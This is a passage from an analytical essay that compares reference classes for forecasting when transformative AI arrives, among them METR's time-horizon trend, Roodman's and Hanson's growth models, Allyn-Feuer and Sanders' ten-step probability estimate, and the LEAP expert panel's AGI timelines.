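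Naam (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. An extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% chance of completing tasks of 26.7 hours. The companies' internal figures imply task lengths of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Comparing the same models narrows the gap, but only to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

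A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if AI's ability at real work is that far behind but grows as fast, the forecast dates slip by a year and a half. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which damages the forecasts more than the factor of 33 does. However, four months is a short period, and he acknowledges that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead.

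Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo had earlier cut his requirement from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He assumed that the horizon doubled every four months, so that judgement alone brought his date forward by about six months.

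By November, Lifland and colleagues were using several other trends, including how much of its research Anthropic had automated and how much faster programmers said AI made them. These trends suggested that between 2027 and mid-2028 there would be an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than its human researchers. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

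### Denials that AI has refuted

Enthusiasts cite Dreyfus on everyday language, Marcus on mathematics, and the researchers who expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. These cases suggest that AI will do what sceptics rule out, and sooner than they think, but they don't suggest a date. The denials are striking as a group because the sceptics had different reasons, yet the same kind of general model proved several of them wrong.

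The obvious weakness of this reference class is survivorship bias, because the class includes a claim that AI can't do something only once AI has done it. It therefore leaves out Lighthill's claim that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, which is still unresolved after 53 years.

Enthusiasts can answer this objection with the full list of milestones from the 2016 survey, on which the experts were somewhat too cautious. But transformative AI may have to do nearly all tasks, and the hardest few could take far longer than the rest.

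### Changes in the rate of economic growth

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides two million years of world output into periods of hunting, farming and industry. In each period, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and about a hundred times faster than in the period before. If the pattern continues, a new period could begin within a century of the paper, with the economy doubling in days. Hanson said that the data suggested this only "weakly". Two past changes between periods are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

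In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, a bigger economy grows faster because it can support more people and more new ideas. The curve therefore gets steeper until it reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that we shouldn't assume growth will stay as steady as it has been recently, not as a literal prediction of infinite output.

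This class covers more history than any other, but a very similar forecast has just failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. They calculated, with some humour, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Its growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper, because richer families chose to have fewer children. World economic growth has not kept accelerating either.

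The usual reply is that AI could restart the acceleration in economic growth, since an economy could then add workers as fast as it could build computers. That is plausible, but this forecast assumes AI has already arrived, so the growth record can't also be used to predict when AI will arrive.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

A very different estimate comes from breaking the future into steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that must happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work, physical work included, at human cost or less by 2043. They gave each a probability that assumed the earlier steps had happened:

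| Step | Their probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | Great progress, but still weak where judgement matters |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Achieved for much of coding and mathematics, where software can check answers |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Cheap for some expert work, unknown for the rest |
| Somebody builds cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Driverless taxis in several cities, but no general-purpose robots |
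| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and power | 46% | Open |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | No derailment so far |

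The product is 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached this figure even though both expected stunning advances in AI and Sanders worked at OpenAI. Like most forecasters, they were generous about their own records. Allyn-Feuer counts as correct his 2016 prediction that self-driving cars limited to a set area would not be near commercial use by 2021, but Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

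Treating the two software steps on their list as now certain raises the probability from 0.4% to 1.7%. If running costs also stop being an obstacle, it rises to about 10%. The cost step therefore matters most, and it depends on a guess about how much computing AI needs. They started from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second for a human brain, with wide uncertainty. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵, at least 100,000 times less, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

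The main objection to multiplying steps is that success at one often makes the others more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research turns out to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and a 70% chance that it turns out to be hard, in which case each has a 40% chance. Each step taken alone then has a 56.5% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives

0.565¹⁰ ≈ 0.3%

but the correct answer is

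0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 18%

because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the mathematical objection. They say their probabilities already allow for earlier successes, and some of the links they considered lower the odds. For example, they expected AGI to make war and regulation more likely. This answers the objection only if they made the adjustments well, which is difficult because people find it hard to imagine a world in which five unlikely things have already happened. They were also pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware progress. METR's estimate that AI has sped up research at Anthropic shows that such links can be strong, though it isn't evidence about chips.

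### The dates side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the expert panel LEAP's answers to a new set of long-range questions, given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of a person.

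The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. People could easily read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

| Basis | What it dates | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of AI | Human-level AI | Later than people now predict |
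| Complete forecast lists | Arrival close to a date set over ten years ahead | 14–45% |
| Slow-spreading technologies | Large gains in productivity | About 2047 to 2102 |
| METR's trend | Software tasks of one working year, at 50% success | Autumn 2028 to mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Refuted denials | Whatever sceptics rule out | Sooner than sceptics expect |
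| Hanson | A new, much faster period of growth | Within a century of 2000 |
| Roodman | Output rising towards infinity | 2047 (median) |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nearly all valuable work, at human cost | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP's experts | AGI, in the panel's sense | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | AGI, in the panel's sense | About 40% by 2047 |

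The year 2047 appears four times, but for four different events, so the agreement is a coincidence.

The panel expected much slower progress than the trend implies. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half doublings, or about five months at METR's current doubling rate and under ten months at its older rate. The median expert expected it by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

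### Class or definition?

Some of these differences come from what counts as AI having arrived, not from evidence about AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI at 0.4%, but the probabilities of their two software steps multiply to 24%. Someone who counts AI as having arrived once the software exists, whatever it costs to run, could use the same table to get a probability 60 times as high. The surveys of AI researchers showed a similar effect when the questions were about occupations instead of tasks.

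The LEAP panel's answers also vary with the definition. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance of a 9 or 10, yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either many experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, or their answers are inconsistent. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

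Lifland's group gives a higher probability to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 than the LEAP panel gives to AI that meets its own definition by 2039. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap, because the AI that Lifland's group describes is at least as hard to build. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Waiting for most of a panel to agree would also add some delay. The rest comes from how much each group relies on recent trends.

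### Choosing and combining classes

A forecaster can also average the estimates from several comparison classes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that recent trends suggest an 80% chance that AI can do nearly all office work by 2040, slow-spreading technologies suggest 20%, and past predictions suggest 5%. Equal weights give 35%, but putting 60% of the weight on trends and splitting the rest equally gives 53%. Adding complete lists as a fourth class, also at 5%, lowers the equally weighted average to 28%, although that class may only duplicate the evidence from past predictions. Averaging keeps the answer from depending on a single class, but the forecaster still has to choose the weights and decide which classes are really separate.

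Another option is to test each class on past cases. Extrapolating trends has worked well for forecasting AI's abilities a year or so ahead, though the forecasts have sometimes been too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she used METR's trend in January to predict a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, but METR's November figure, measured on a new set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her forecast. A detailed scenario did worse, and it predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

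Technologies that spread slowly have been the better guide to when a new technology affects jobs and output. A reasonable forecast therefore uses trends to estimate when AI will be able to do the work, then adds a delay based on past technologies. If AI can do most office work by 2030 and the delay is about 25 years, as it was for the microprocessor, the large effects come in about 2055. If AI cuts the delay to ten years, they come in 2040. But nobody can test a twenty-year forecast of AI yet, and a trend can fail even after fitting a long record, as von Foerster's curve did after fitting two thousand years of data.

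The third option is to ask what caused the results in each class and whether the same causes apply to AI. Electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories, so a forecaster would ask how much firms will have to rebuild for AI. This option comes closest to what Yudkowsky wanted, and it makes arguments about classes more productive because people can check the causes. However, a forecaster can get the causes wrong or leave some out.

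Lifland's group has a causal model that simulates how AI speeds up its own development. In August 2026, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group now infers a speedup of that size from METR's report. It has looked into why the model underestimated the speedup so badly, but has not reached a firm conclusion.
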